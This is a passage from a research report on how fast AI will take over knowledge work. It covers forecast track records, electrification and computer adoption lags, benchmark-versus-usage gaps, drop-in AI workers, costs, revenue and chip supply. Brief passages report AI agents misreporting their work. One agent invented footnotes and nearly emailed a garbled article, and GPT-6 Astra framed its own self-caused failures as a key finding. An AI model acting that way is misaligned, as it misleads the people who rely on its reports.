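Leaders of AI companies made bold predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026, and the only correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

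In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) assesses company leaders' forecasts much more favorably. Reviewing the previous 18 months, Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months typically took six to eighteen.

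The two verdicts differ mainly because the Ledger checks whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. The Ledger also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to fail than a leader's ordinary ones. Amodei missed his deadline, but in 2026 he said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. That falls short of AI writing 90% of all code, but his prediction was far from a complete failure. A one-year error hardly matters to someone deciding between 2030 and 2050, but it could determine whether the claim that AI will automate white-collar work before 2028 proves true.

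Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, and most of its predictions are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to judge.

### Benchmarks and jobs

A forecast of job automation depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI's test scores to rise and on what they think a given score means for a job. They can be wrong about both in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and believed that an AI that good could replace most accountants. Their date for the medal was ten years too late. But if they had known the true date, they would have wrongly predicted mass redundancies in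 accounting for 2025.

The superforecasters' low forecasts for MATH and MMLU do not show that they underestimate the automation of work. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as two people who disagree about AGI mainly because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmarks. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

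Medicine supplies an old case. The Ledger's missed predictions include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its forecasting benchmark. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, having argued a year earlier that it could not. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so nobody has compared today's AI with today's superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, since matching old human scores does not establish that a client could do without human forecasters.

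The revenue figures are the best evidence on the other side. Revenue almost quintupled in a year, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, which shows that customers found AI more useful than even enthusiasts had expected. This fits poorly with Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. But revenue can grow that fast because of a few uses, such as programming, and $30 billion is a small fraction of what employers pay knowledge workers.

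### Judging a forecast of something that happens once

Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, which takes many forecasts to check. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts were generally well calibrated but biased in some highly consequential areas. A take-off will happen at most once, so nobody can check take-off forecasts this way, and good calibration on elections or prices may not carry over to them.

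A few more years without a take-off would also be weak evidence about which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a take-off a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. The first would put the chance of five years without one at 90%, and the second at 59%, so five such years would favour the first by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who predicts no take-off every year will be right until the year one happens. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly, but neither rule could ever predict a sudden take-off.

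The experts' better record on nearer-term AI questions still supports moving towards their longer-term forecasts, but not very far. The same tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A reader who trusted both groups equally would start at 5%. Treating the experts' record as evidence of 2.5 to 1 in their favour raises the estimate to just under 7%. If the four AI results had been independent, it would rise to almost 9%.

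Even this small step assumes that people who predict benchmarks well also predict AGI well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar link, between accuracy on questions that had come due and views on existential risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Sarma and colleagues propose holding regular tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years ahead and giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do well. This would make it easier to tell who understands the pace of AI progress, but it would help less in judging who is right about jobs unless the questions also covered what AI does in workplaces. The next questions from the 2022 tournament, including those on AGI and on how many people have or want jobs, come due in 2030, too late to help judge a forecast for 2027.

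## Why do many expect adoption to take a decade or more?

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the early 1880s, but they did not supply half of the mechanical power in American manufacturing until about 1919. Economists who expect AI to spread slowly usually reason from cases like this. If AI follows the same pattern, people could still be doing most knowledge work ten or twenty years after AI becomes able to do it.

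### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David made electrification the standard comparison for computers in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electricity generator). Inventors had patented the light bulb in 1880, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting by 1900, according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, an account of David's work. Factories adopted electricity just as slowly. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates the first factory motors to about 1883, two years after Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London. The figures for 1919 and 1929 come from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, and Devine (1983) gives almost the same share for 1929.

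| Year | Share of US factories' mechanical power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| About 1883 | First motors |
| 1900 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Productivity took even longer to respond. For about three decades up to the end of the First World War, the output that American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year, which adds up to at most 35% over thirty years. Between 1919 and 1929 it rose by 76%. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something most factories had in common.

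In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept this system and used each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so companies could put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked. Many waited until the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

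Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its price fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual factories. This shift required political changes as well as engineering, because the new utilities had to escape regulation by town governments. Hiring changed too. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Companies became more selective about whom they hired and kept workers longer, which suited electrified factories because they were easily disrupted and needed reliable staff.

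Electric motors took roughly 14 years to reach nearly 80% of factory power, counting from about 1915, when electricity became cheap. Most of that lag probably reflects the time it takes to replace old factories and reorganise work. People often cite a forty-year lag for electrification, but for much of that time electric power was too expensive to do the job profitably, and this report does not count those years as adoption lag.

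Countries that start later can also go faster. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as America's. Britain could copy methods that American companies had spent decades working out, but it gained less from them than America had. British manufacturing productivity grew 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that education was part of the reason, because American high schools were producing the adaptable workers that the new factories needed, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them.

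### Computers and the missing productivity gain

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US productivity growth, after allowing for changes in labour and capital, fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. Output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972 but by only 0.83% from 1988 to 1996. Its growth rose to around 2% after 1997, more than two decades after the first personal computers went on sale.

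Computers were also a smaller part of the economy than they seemed. David cites an estimate by the economist Daniel Sichel that companies' stocks of hardware and software grew by 17% and 15% a year between 1987 and 1993, but earned only about 0.9% and 0.7% of national income. Because these shares were so small, even such fast growth added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth, which is each growth rate multiplied by its share (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7).

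David thought this was only part of the answer, since it did not explain why productivity growth had collapsed. He saw the slowdown as a transition. A technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and ways of thinking, which David thought typically take decades to put in place. Productivity can even fall in the meantime, because companies spend money on failed experiments and their old equipment loses value.

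The personal computer's design may have added to the delay. David and Wright point out that manufacturers built it as a general-purpose machine, so each business had to adapt it to its own tasks. A tool designed for one job would have raised productivity in that job more directly. Today's AI models are similarly general, and a company that buys access to one still has to figure out which parts of its work to change.

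In 1999, David and Wright thought the comparison with electric motors showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. They did not think it proved that productivity would surge or that computers would spread along the same curve, because that would depend on policies and business decisions that nobody had yet made. The same caution applies to using the dynamo's forty-year timeline as a forecast for AI.

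### How long technologies take to reach a country

The widest historical evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Their 2008 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries had adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, and the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010 put the average at 45 years. Later studies of more technologies got similar results. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, found 41 years for 31.

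An average of 45 years is a poor forecast for any particular technology, because adoption times vary widely. In the 2008 version the standard deviation was 39 years, so a technology one standard deviation faster than average would have arrived after only eight years. Just over half of the variation came from differences between technologies, and 18% from differences between countries.

Newer technologies have also arrived faster. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration ran throughout the two centuries they studied, so it began long before the internet. Lags shortened most in the countries that had been slowest to adopt them. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

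The bigger problem for a forecast about AI is that the lag measures only the time from a technology's invention until a country starts using it, not how long the country then takes to use it for most of the relevant work. Comin and Mestieri separate the two by comparing curves of use over time, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. A curve with the usual shape that begins 30 years later means the technology arrived 30 years late, while a curve that is lower throughout means the country uses the technology less intensively.

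AI already reaches most countries with almost no lag, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model soon after its release. How intensively countries use it matters more. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones on average, and that this gap was wider for recent technologies than for those from 200 years ago. Evidence that arrival lags are shortening therefore supports only part of the case for rapid adoption, because a country can get a technology early and still use it sparingly for decades.

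### Four speed limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument about AI on this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over several decades. They divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into stages, any of which can delay the rest.

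| Stage | What has to happen | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable AI methods | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | Companies build tools that work reliably in a particular job | Costly errors, safety rules, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and companies decide to use the tools | Habits, training and existing ways of working |
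| Institutional change | Organisations, professions and laws adapt | Experimentation, politics and regulation |

Games and driving illustrate the second of these limits. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, and more driving produced better data for improving the technology. But their progress took more than two decades, because a company could only put more cars on the road once the previous version was safe enough.

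Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes can still be too expensive for AI to learn by trial and error on real customers. Much of the knowledge the work requires is also unwritten, and AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Privacy rules can stop a hospital or bank from sharing its data with an AI developer.

The essay also warns against measuring adoption by the number of users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20% used a personal computer within three years. But most people used AI only occasionally, and their total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Computers were also expensive, so someone who bought one probably meant to use it a lot. Depending on the measure, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

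Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the work people do to change. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people are paid for something else. AI might eventually do everything office workers did in 2025 while most office workers still have jobs, doing tasks that didn't exist then. This is a good reason for forecasters to specify which year's work they mean, as Davidson does by weighting tasks by their value in 2020, but it isn't evidence that AI will be slow to take over the work people do now.

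They mainly argue that the later stages limit how quickly AI has effects, however fast its methods improve. This holds only if people continue to do most of the product development and reorganisation. Their essay gives no probabilities and describes what they consider the median outcome. This leaves room for a sudden take-off as an unlikely case, though they reject fast take-off scenarios in general.

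### Self-improving AI and the end of jobs

Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He accepts that people should take recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successor) seriously and that companies may achieve it in the lab. But he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

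Narayanan's main reason is that AI could reach one of four goals (improving itself, thinking like a person, transforming the economy and becoming superintelligent) without reaching the others. AI that improves itself might only get faster and cheaper to run, since a computer can easily check speed and cost. A cure for cancer would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Transforming the economy depends on integrating AI with existing systems, making professional knowledge available to it, improving its reliability and changing regulations. Narayanan expects this transformation to happen over a couple of decades even if the models stop improving, and in that sense he agrees with people who say AGI is already here.

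Narayanan's estimate of a couple of decades combines the adoption lag with the time AI needs to become capable, as this report defines those terms. An AI that isn't reliable or knowledgeable enough to do a lawyer's work is not yet capable of it. The adoption lag covers only the time spent on integration, regulation and reorganisation after those problems are solved, so it could be much shorter than a couple of decades.

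Narayanan's main example is software engineering. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that the engineer understands and can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much. Narayanan thinks the remaining parts are growing, which would reduce the gain. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting.

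He also points to occupations that were predicted to disappear but haven't. The number of radiologists has grown, and the number of translators has stayed fairly stable, although machine translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago. This is good evidence against sudden mass redundancy, but weak evidence of a long adoption lag, because employment can hold up even when adoption is fast. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, according to Narayanan, and cheaper scans have increased demand. Similarly, AI could now be producing most of the world's translations while human translators stay busy with the rest.

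Narayanan argued in the keynote that AI was nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity. Two months later, AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. He had allowed for exceptions in narrow fields and called his views on creativity hypotheses, but those views now look less certain. The proof does not affect his points about clinical trials, regulation and integration, which do not depend on how inventive AI is.

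### The economists' reasons

The economists who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance also explained their growth forecasts, and many of their reasons resemble David's. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only several decades after they came into widespread use. Others expected uneven gains, with some sectors held back by their reliance on human labour. Companies take time to integrate new tools, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. In the meantime, spending on computing power might displace other investment without making anyone more productive.

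They also mentioned ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. These could slow economic growth even if every company adopted AI tomorrow, so an economist who forecasts low growth does not necessarily expect slow adoption.

Even if the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall only from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Those jobs are about 6% of the workforce, and the forecast is for twenty years after AI becomes able to do nearly all of the workforce's mental work. Annual economic growth would be 3.5%, compared with 2.5% in the forecast that didn't assume this scenario.

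These numbers make sense only if adoption is very slow, people find a great deal of new work, or both. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The economists were also very unsure, and their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that disagreement among experts came mainly from different views about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from views about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI laboratories would do little to settle the disagreement.

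### How far use trails test scores

Two benchmarks come closest to measuring AI on paid work, and their results differ greatly. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on job tasks from many parts of the US economy, and hundreds of experts helped make the tasks realistic. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched experts in those industries. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects, and the best system's success rate was still only 16.1% in mid-2026.

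Surveys of actual use give lower figures than GDPval would suggest:

| Measure of use | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) |
| Computing and publishing companies that use AI | Over 60% | Same |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) |
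| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Same |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) |

None of these figures measures the share of work that AI does. A business counts as a user if one employee drafts emails with AI, and a daily user may use it for only five minutes a day. If the 16% of employees who use AI every day each gave it an eighth of their work, AI would do only 2% of all work (0.16 × 0.125), not counting its work for less frequent users. That figure is within the range Narayanan and Kapoor gave for 2024.

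Other data suggest wider use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites figures from the payments company Ramp in which nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, but says it is unclear how much the average person's use has increased. The McKinsey figure is another reason for caution, because the share of companies reporting an effect on profit was flat even though use at work was rising.

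### Slow adoption or overstated ability?

The gap between AI's test scores and its use is an adoption lag only if AI can do the work. One way to check is to look at people who already want to use AI, know how to use it and have permission. Adoption is lagging if they get acceptable work from AI but other employers doing the same work don't use it. If even these people can't get acceptable work from it, the problem is AI's ability.

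In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI tried this with three parts of his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- **Writing an article about a set of forecasting results.** After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many errors that the writer would rather have started again.
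- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** One agent could not reliably copy and paste the text. Another copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

During the last task, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer would have had good reason not to let that agent work alone. The writer gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. The trial was short and covered only one person's job, and newer agents may do better, but old equipment, training and regulation did not cause the failures.

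GDPval missed these problems because a benchmark has to use tasks that are clear, self-contained and quick to grade. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to professional exams. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. The tasks that would change a profession most are often the hardest to turn into a benchmark. Preparing a legal filing, for example, is much harder to test than legal knowledge because it involves judgement about strategy, on which good lawyers may disagree.

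An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. If an agent that scores 70% always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those. But if it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency, along with how well agents cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and avoid irreversible damage. Over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

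Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between test results and actual use comes from overstated ability. Suppose GDPval results imply that AI could do 50 of every 100 hours of knowledge work, that a skilled and willing user could get acceptable results for only 15, and that employers use AI for 3. Overstated ability would then account for 35 hours of the 47-hour gap, and adoption lag for the other 12. The figure of 15 is close to AI's score on the Remote Labor Index, but it is probably too low, because AI can do useful parts of projects that it can't finish. If the figure were 30, overstated ability would account for 20 hours and adoption lag for 27.

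The pattern of use also suggests that AI's ability affects adoption. Use is highest in computing and publishing, where AI is strongest at much of the work. If habit and bureaucracy were the only obstacles, use would probably follow AI's strengths less closely. But technology companies are also quick to try new tools, so this evidence is only suggestive. The flat profit figure fits either explanation, since companies may not be benefiting because AI isn't good enough or because, like early buyers of electric motors, they have added it to old ways of working.

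Overstated ability therefore probably explains most of the gap between GDPval and everyday use, and slow adoption explains a smaller part. This weakens one common argument for a long lag. AI can't yet do most knowledge work reliably, so the adoption lag for that work hasn't begun, and today's low use is not evidence of how long it will last. Programming should provide the earliest useful measurement of the lag, because AI can already do much of the coding and companies have had strong reasons to use it. But Narayanan estimates that coding is only about a third of an engineer's job, so a count of AI-written code would miss the rest, and the lag for that work will start only when AI can do it too.

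## Would AI that can do whole jobs be adopted faster?

If AI could do a whole job, employers could probably adopt it much faster than factories adopted electric motors, because they would have little to rebuild. A company that hires a remote bookkeeper supplies a login, an email address and some instructions, and expects useful work within weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* used the term "drop-in remote worker" for AI that a company could take on in the same way. A chatbot is harder to adopt because someone has to decide which parts of the job to give it, prepare the material and fit the results back into the work.

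On this view, companies would adopt strong AI quickly, so the slow adoption of weaker tools like chatbots is a poor basis for predicting how fast it would spread. Many companies might still be reorganising around the weaker tools when an AI appeared that could do whole jobs without any reorganisation, and they would then have little reason to finish.

Part of the advantage comes from the definition of a drop-in worker, though. Such a system must be able to pick up unwritten rules, use the company's software and notice its own mistakes, and Narayanan treats much of that as the slow part of adoption. If AI developers have to solve these problems first, adoption takes less time but the AI arrives later. For example, if AI that needs five years of reorganisation arrived in 2028, and AI that needs only one year arrived in 2032, employers would be using AI for the job in 2033 either way. Drop-in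 workers would lead to earlier adoption only if developers can solve the problems for everyone faster than employers can solve them one company at a time. That seems likely for skills every office needs, such as using a web browser, and less likely for knowledge that only one company has.

### No AI is a drop-in worker yet

Epoch AI tests AI on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer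 test from 17 November, in which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees.

Fable 5.1 was good enough at one of the tasks. It usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. This fits the drop-in argument, though it is only one task at an organisation that studies AI. An organisation can use AI with almost no reorganisation once the work is good enough, but if the work is only 65% right, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

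AI is also getting better at operating ordinary software through the screen, which could let companies adopt it without replacing their old systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Employers would not keep a worker who failed more than a quarter of such tasks, but a year or two of similar progress could remove this obstacle.

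Todd describes an informal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, in which one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the tools around it, and nobody thought this was possible for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question further. Anthropic is also about the easiest place for the model to start work, because the staff there know its weaknesses.

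### Copying, self-installation and new companies

People have to be trained one at a time, but if a developer makes AI good at processing insurance claims, every insurer could use a copy the same day. However, the copy would lack the insurer's customer records and unwritten rules, and privacy law might restrict what the insurer could give it. Clerks make different mistakes, whereas the copies could all misread the same clause and get every claim that depends on it wrong. A careful insurer would therefore begin with a small trial.

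AI could also do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, such as connecting databases and writing down procedures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of users of Codex, the coding agent OpenAI released in April 2025, now have it follow "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex work. Use is growing fastest among people outside software development, so some employees are evidently adapting an agent to their own work. But a person still has to approve the agent's access to the payroll, and a proposal that AI writes faster still has to wait for a committee that meets once a month.

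New companies could avoid all this by using AI from the start and taking customers from slower rivals. This has often happened with new technologies, but it takes time. An entrant that started with 1% of a market and tripled its share every year would need more than three and a half years to reach half the market. It would also need licences, customers' trust and, in many industries, data that its rivals already hold. The median expert in LEAP expects it to take until 2032 for three companies with five or fewer employees to report $10 billion valuations. Competition is more likely to speed up adoption by frightening established companies into acting early than by replacing them.

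### Falling prices

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. The estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century to 1973. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

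How fast the price falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that it fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. None of these tests resembles an office job, so the 13-fold figure is only a rough guide to how quickly AI labour would get cheaper.

Factory owners waited decades for electricity to become cheap. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI within a year would nearly eliminate that kind of delay. If AI could do a job but cost five times the worker's wage, it would cost less than 40% of that wage a year later.

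For much office work, however, the price of AI is already a minor cost. Todd estimates that Claude Code can do an hour-long coding task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. A further 13-fold fall in the AI's price would save the employer only 28 cents. If a person on the same pay spends 12 minutes checking the result, the check costs $6, twenty times as much as the AI. Cheaper AI won't reduce that cost unless it is also more reliable.

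### Users and revenue

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in a year, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These products are easier to try than electric motors were for factory owners. But the figures measure only how quickly AI can reach people, not how much of their work it does.

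Revenue is better evidence, because companies are unlikely to keep increasing their spending on something useless. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that in April 2026 OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT.

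If revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). That would be $10,000 a year for each US knowledge worker if they were the only users. Spending that much would be hard to explain unless AI was doing a large amount of work. But growth usually slows as companies get bigger.

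### Software development, the occupation furthest along

AI companies had good reasons to begin with programming. According to Epoch AI, the United States has 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. A computer can test code, programmers need no licence, and the people building the AI are programmers. If adoption is slow in programming, it will probably be slower almost everywhere else.

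AI adoption has not been slow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites a survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day in mid-2025. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Little more than a year after Codex's release, almost everyone at OpenAI uses it, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for work there.

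OpenAI is an extreme case, since its staff understand the tool and are strongly encouraged to use it. Johnston and colleagues found that use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Most of the team work for OpenAI, and two of the outside academics were its paid contractors. Their study also measures activity more than results. The median OpenAI researcher had AI generate over 50 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean researchers got 50 times as much done.

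The evidence suggests the lag for AI-written code is a year or less at leading technology companies and perhaps a few years elsewhere. The lag for the rest of a programmer's job has not started, and Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to keep shifting to other work as AI takes over tasks. For example, if AI prepared questions for podcast interviews better than Epoch's staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Programming is also a small part of the economy. Patel estimates that information technology is 1% of it, and well-defined coding a small fraction of that.

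Mathematicians have adopted AI even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians being more open about their use of AI. They can use it without asking a client, a regulator or an IT department, and they can check a proof before publishing it. Professions that meet those conditions can apparently change within months of AI becoming useful to them.

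### Is there enough computing power?

AI can't take over most knowledge work until there are enough chips to run it. *Counting AGIs* sets out the usual method for estimating how many AI workers could run at once, which is to divide the available computing power by the amount one worker needs. Li and Bye used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run.

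They estimate that these chips, running top models, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so this means 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, who together work 4 billion hours a week. About 24 million agents could cover that if each agent hour replaced one human hour.

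But only some of the chips would serve knowledge workers in the United States. In a revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power serves paying customers, with the rest going to uses such as training and research. The table is also based on the assumption that half of this 20% goes to American employers.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers whose hours the agents could match | 140 million | 700 million |
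| With 20% of computing power serving customers | 28 million | 140 million |
| With half of that in the United States | 14 million | 70 million |
| Share of 100 million US knowledge workers | 14% | 70% |

On these assumptions, the chips made by the end of 2027 could take over most US knowledge work only near the top of the range. The range depends heavily on the assumptions. If all the work had to happen during office hours, agents would be idle for most of the week and the range would fall to 3–17%. If agents worked three times as fast as people, the original range would rise to 42–210%.

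Whether chips run short depends mostly on the size of the model. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. After the same two deductions, that would be enough to replace the American knowledge workforce eight times over. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the kind of model that powers agents today. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips and about 31 gigawatts of power. The estimates for top models imply only one to five agents per chip. A shortage is therefore likely if a drop-in worker has to be the largest and newest model, but not if a much cheaper model that is a year or two old can do the job.

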